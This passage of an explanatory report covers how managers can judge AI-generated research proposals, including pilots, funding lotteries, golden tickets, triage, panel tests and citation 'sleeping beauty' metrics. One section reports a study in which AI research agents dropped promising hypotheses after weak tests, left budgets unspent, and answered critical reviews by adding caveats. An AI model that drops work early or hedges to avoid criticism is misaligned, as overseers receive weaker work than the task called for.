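The managers can therefore disagree widely about importance and still agree on the pilot, as long as they all put the gain above €9.6 million. They also don't need to know exactly how good their panel is. Depending on what they assume about it, the rota has about a 7% or a 2% chance of being right after the panel's rejection. The pilot is worth running at either figure, though at 2% the average gain is only €42,000. If the chance were above 32%, they should skip the pilot and start the programme, because the pilot would wrongly stop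 one right idea in five.

The managers are most likely to misjudge the share of wrong framings that pass. If the pilot relies on the same faulty "doctor" field as the original proposal, that share might be 30%. A pass would then raise the chance to only 10%, at which the programme breaks even, and the managers would have spent €50,000 for nothing. So they should check the field against the rota before they pay for the pilot. They should also write down the pass mark in advance, since the plan saves money only if they stop after a failure.

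### AI agents that gave up too early

A pilot can also go wrong because whoever runs it drops a good idea after a weak test. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents did this repeatedly. The researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, so that the agents couldn't look up the findings. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate computing time for experiments. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

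The grades were 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, almost without help, and their opening hypotheses resembled the authors' own early ideas. But they tested these hypotheses on small datasets that were hand-picked or artificial, and abandoned them when the results were poor. Because each agent started with its most ambitious idea, abandoning ideas this way left it with its least interesting one. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

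AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults as the human experts, and the agents' own reviewing assistant never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents gave too much weight to one outside reviewing tool that was more lenient than the others.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The agents had to produce a paper and had no option to report that they had failed. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions showed most of the same problems, but Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test what was then Anthropic's strongest model. People posed both questions, so the study doesn't test whether an agent can choose a good one.

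It is still a useful warning about pilots. If the rota pilot had only a 30% chance of detecting a correct framing, it would lose money on average. The managers should therefore set the number of patients and the length of the pilot themselves, and not let the AI system decide when an idea has failed.

### Small grants first

Some research funders already pay for a small test before a large project. The Austrian Science Fund's (FWF) 1000 Ideas programme awards up to €175,000 for two years to unusually risky research. Grant holders can then use their results to apply for larger grants. The fund commissioned an evaluation of the programme, *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program* (Vingre, Machado and colleagues, 2026).

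About a fifth of the grant holders who answered a survey said their original approach had failed, though nearly two thirds said they had gained valuable insights even where the results didn't support their hypotheses. One project found that switching off a single gene raised the survival of mice with cerebral malaria from 0% to 100%. Projects have reported €47.5 million in later funding, compared with the €16.3 million the FWF spent. That is encouraging, but these researchers might have won some of the money anyway, and winning it doesn't show that they discovered anything.

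Vingre and colleagues also found that citations varied more among funded 1000 Ideas projects than among the FWF's ordinary projects (standard deviations of 3.0 and 2.5). They took this as evidence that the programme enables riskier research. But citations varied almost as much among the programme's rejected applicants as among its grant holders (2.97 against 3.01), so the programme may mainly attract people whose results already vary a lot. The FWF intends to keep 1000 Ideas as a separate programme if its budget for 2027–2029 allows.

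### Lotteries among fundable proposals

The FWF also awards some of these grants by lottery, among proposals that its jury has found worth funding. The case for a lottery is that reviewers can remove weak proposals but can't reliably rank the good ones, as the studies of reviewer disagreement suggest. Vingre reports in *Funding high-risk research* that with the lottery, applicants' past citations mattered less to who won and the novelty of their work mattered more. But a fair draw gives every shortlisted proposal the same odds, so any advantage for novel work must come from the jury's shortlist or from chance. The full evaluation treats this finding as only indicative, because few proposals reached the draw.

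The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany made a more direct comparison in its "Experiment!" programme, which received more than 5,000 applications and awarded 183 grants. According to DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025), a jury sorted anonymous proposals into "top", "entry in lottery" and "not fundable". The foundation then funded some proposals chosen by the jury and others drawn by lot. The two sets of projects had very similar publications, patents and effects on careers, and the lottery funded more women, early-career researchers and projects in small subjects. This suggests that the jury's final choices added little once it had removed the weak proposals, though with so few grants a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed.

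A lottery also creates a fair comparison group. A health research funder in New Zealand has drawn lots among shortlisted applicants since 2013, and Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024) treated the draw as a randomised trial in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*. Winners published 0.95 times as many papers as losers. But there were only 88 researchers, and the 95% interval ran from 0.67 to 1.39, so the grants could have reduced output by a third or raised it by more than a third. A funder that keeps records of every draw could eventually collect enough data to show whether funding works.

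If the panel can't rank five proposals and the hospital has money for only two pilots, the managers could draw lots. They should then follow all five proposals, because another network may test one that wasn't chosen.

### One reviewer's right to fund

Averaging reviewers' scores can bury a proposal that one reviewer loves. A golden ticket, which gives each reviewer one decisive vote, is meant to prevent this. At the Villum Foundation, three panel members independently rate each anonymous application, and the foundation tries to fund every application that receives a golden ticket (*Villum Experiment selection process*, 2025). After an earlier round, the foundation found that a sizable share of its successful grants would have been rejected under a consensus system, according to Science|Business (*US National Science Foundation looks to shake up funding*, 2023). The rule therefore changes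 which projects win, but this doesn't show that the chosen projects are better.

Feliciani (2026), in *Wildcard in the review panel*, points out that reviewers who use their ticket before hearing from the others may waste it on a proposal that would have been funded anyway. If they wait until after the discussion, they may be afraid to use it once they learn that everyone else dislikes the proposal. Feliciani also warns that few projects are funded because of a ticket, so a funder may need many years to judge the rule.

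*Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026) concludes that a funder with money for a few more proposals than its panel selected does better to fund those that narrowly missed out than to give individual reviewers golden tickets to choose proposals themselves. This fits the earlier finding that disagreement among reviewers is no sign of hidden promise. The US National Science Foundation has proposed trials of golden tickets in its budget request for 2027. Until such trials produce results, the managers should use golden tickets only in small pilots.

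### Support people for longer

Another approach is to fund researchers and let them choose the projects. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared two ways of funding American life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) funds scientists for five years at a time and usually renews their funding at least once. The first review is fairly lenient, and scientists who aren't renewed get two more years of funding while they look for other support. Typical NIH grants are shorter, pay for a specified project and are harder to renew after a failure.

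MIT News reports that the study compared 73 HHMI scientists with NIH-funded scientists of similar achievement, including 393 winners of early-career prizes. HHMI scientists published 39% more papers than the prize winners and 96% more papers among the 1% most cited. They also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited work from before their appointment. More successes and more failures suggest that they took bigger risks.

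HHMI didn't choose its scientists at random, though, and may have spotted promise that the study couldn't measure. A post on the blog Nintil calls the effect "perhaps too good to be true" and expresses doubt that the model would work beyond a small elite.

An overseer can combine long-term support with the pilot plan by stopping a failed project and continuing to pay the people. The pilot plan saves money by stopping after a failure, but in the theory behind the study, people explore more if an early failure doesn't end their funding. Mario Capecchi did something similar without permission after NIH reviewers turned down his gene-altering plan in 1980. The reviewers had liked two other projects in the same application, and he took the money and put almost all his effort into the rejected plan.

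The hospital could give one analyst two years to test the AI system's proposals, and judge the analyst on the whole two years. If the rota pilot failed in the third month, the analyst would move on to the next proposal and would have no reason to hide the result.

### When thousands of proposals arrive

So far the managers have had enough time to consider each proposal. If an AI system sends them thousands, their time becomes the scarcest resource. Even when people collect the problems, they keep only a few. In *Apodex Discovery*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 561 industries to find valuable problems for testing AI systems. They assembled 423 problems and kept 20 for the first release.

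Suppose the hospital's system sends 2,000 proposals, of which 40 are right. A full review takes five hours of people's time, so reviewing them all would take 10,000 hours, and the managers have 400. They should put the cheapest checks first:

1. Software removes duplicates and incomplete records, such as those that name no refuting result, and runs any formal proofs through a checker.
2. An AI judge scores the rest, and about a sixth go forward.
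3. A person spends half an hour on each of these, looking for a fatal flaw.
4. The panel gives the survivors a full review.
5. The best of them get a pilot.

The table shows what might happen before the full review. The rates are invented, and they overstate how well the AI judge would do, since AI judges' ratings correlate only weakly with scientists' ratings.

| After this stage | Right ideas left | Wrong ideas left | People's hours used |
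|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 40 | 1,960 | 0 |
| Automatic checks | 38 | 980 | 0 |
| AI judge | 23 | 147 | 0 |
| Half-hour reading | 18 | 44 | 85 |

The panel can review the remaining 62 proposals in 310 hours, which brings the total to 395 hours. The share of right ideas has risen from 2% to 29%, but the managers have lost 22 of the 40 right ideas, including 15 that the AI judge removed.

The managers would only learn this by looking at what the judge rejected. The judge rejected 848 proposals, 15 of which were right, so a random sample of 20 has only about a 30% chance of including one of the 15. A sample of about 150 would have a 95% chance, but would take 750 hours. They should therefore add up the results of small samples over several rounds, and not feel reassured if the first finds nothing.

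The managers could also test a triage stage before relying on it. Stafford (2026) describes a "shadow experiment" that tests whether funding agencies' staff can predict which proposals are least likely to succeed, without the predictions affecting any decisions. The organisers are recruiting funding schemes to take part. Similarly, the managers could have the AI judge score one round of proposals, ignore its scores, and later check how many of the panel's favourites it would have removed.

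Another way to save time is to have applicants review each other. The Volkswagen Foundation's *Distributed Peer Review (DPR)* reports that this cut the time each person spent on reviews by about 60%, although each application received at least three times as much attention in total. It works because every new applicant is also a new reviewer. An AI system that sends 2,000 proposals adds no independent reviewers, and if it reviewed its own work, the same mistakes could affect both the proposals and the reviews.

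A simpler remedy is to limit the system to its best 50 proposals. The system then does the first stage of triage, and it too will miss some good ideas, so the managers should ask how many proposals it discarded and read a few of them. Kirgis and colleagues make the related point that a developer can submit many AI-written papers to a conference and report only those that succeed.

### Test the overseers

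The managers still don't know how often their panel rejects correct ideas. They can learn more by giving the panel cases whose answers the managers already know.

One test is to have the panel decide again on past proposals, using only the evidence available at the time. About half should be ideas that later worked and half ideas that failed, because a panel could get full marks on a set of successes by accepting everything. The proposals should come from the network's own files, with names and dates removed, because any reviewer would recognise a famous case such as Wegener's.

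Wang, Feng and colleagues use a similar design to test AI systems. Some of their tasks have outcomes that people already know but the AI system can't see. They also score how a system approached a task, for instance whether it considered rival explanations. The judge doesn't know which system it was or whether it succeeded. To help separate good judgment from luck, the hospital could ask an outsider to score the panel's reasoning in the same way.

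Replays give only rough answers when there are few cases. If the panel rejects 8 of 20 ideas that later worked, its estimated rate of false rejection is 40%, but the 95% interval runs from about 19% to 64%. The files also leave out ideas that would have worked but that nobody tried.

The managers can also plant flawed proposals among the real ones. The flaw might be an obvious confounder in a comparison, a definition that nothing satisfies, or a dataset that doesn't exist. To test judgments of importance, they could plant a question whose answer follows from its own definitions. They should tell reviewers that some proposals are plants, add sound proposals in the same style, and remove all the plants before awarding money. If the panel misses six out of ten planted confounders, its approval is weak evidence that the rota's statistics are sound.

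Finally, overseers can send some proposals to two panels and see how often they agree. Social Science Space's *Could Distributed Peer Review Better Decide Grant Funding?* (2025) describes a comparison of applicants' reviews with a traditional panel's on the same Volkswagen proposals. Eight out of ten applications that the applicants recommended also reached the panel's final stage, though reaching that stage is easier than winning a grant. Raw agreement can also mislead because two panels that each accept a fifth of proposals at random will agree on about 68% of them, mostly by rejecting the same ones. This test also measures only consistency, so two panels with the same blind spot could agree and both be wrong.

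### When to reopen a rejected proposal

All these tests depend on good records. For each proposal, the managers should record the system's original wording, their estimates of the chance, gain and cost, each reviewer's main reason, and what fact would change their decision. They should also set a date to review the proposal again, because people recognize the value of some ideas only after many years.

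Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, devised a measure of this delay. A "sleeping beauty" is a paper that few people cite for years and many cite later. The measure compares a paper's citations with a straight line from its first year to its peak year. If *cₜ* is the number of citations in year *t* after publication, *m* is the peak year and *ℓₜ* is the height of the line, then

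*ℓₜ* = *c*₀ + (*cₘ* − *c*₀) × *t* / *m*

*B* = the sum, from *t* = 0 to *m*, of (*ℓₜ* − *cₜ*) / max(1, *cₜ*)

The "beauty coefficient" *B* is large if a paper's citations stay far below the line for a long time and then rise steeply. Dividing by *cₜ* reduces the score of a paper that already had some readers, and the 1 prevents division by zero. The following example is for a paper that peaks at ten citations in year 5.

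| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Line | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Gap | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| Gap ÷ max(1, citations) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 0 |

The last row adds up to *B* = 15. A paper whose citations rose steadily along the line would score 0. The awakening year is the year when citations are furthest below the line, which here is year 4.

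Ke and colleagues calculated *B* for 22 million papers and found no natural boundary between sleeping beauties and the rest. A 1906 paper on adsorption, the way substances stick to surfaces, had the highest score, 11,600. Its citations began to rise sharply in 2002. Citations of a famous 1935 paper on quantum mechanics by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen began to rise sharply in 1994.

An overseer can't calculate a useful *B* for a proposal that is still asleep, because the formula needs the peak in citations. But old papers can show how long recognition tends to take in a field. The managers could take papers on hospital organisation from 30 years ago, select the 1% with the highest *B*, and note how long each took to awaken. If, to use invented figures, a quarter had awoken within four years, half within nine and three quarters within sixteen, those would be reasonable times to reopen rejected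 proposals. The method can't show how likely a proposal is to awaken, because it includes only papers that did.

The checks should become less frequent over time. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) cites Anthony van Raan's finding that the chance of awakening from a deep sleep falls rapidly as the sleep gets longer.

The managers should also look beyond the original field. For about 80% of the 1,000 papers with the highest *B*, at least three quarters of the citations came from other disciplines. Citations in papers may also not reflect practical uses. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) calculated one *B* from citations in papers and another from citations in patents, and found a correlation of only 0.09 between them. For the rota, the managers should ask whether other hospitals have changed their schedules, as well as whether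 anyone has published on the subject.

Some events should reopen a proposal before its date. If the rota pilot fails, the chance that the framing is right falls from 4% to about 0.9%. Repeating the same kind of pilot would be pointless, because even a pass would raise the chance to only about 7%, below the 10% the programme needs to break even. The record should therefore list what would make another test worthwhile, such as a randomised trial at another network, more reliable records of who was responsible for each patient, or a much cheaper way to change the rotas.
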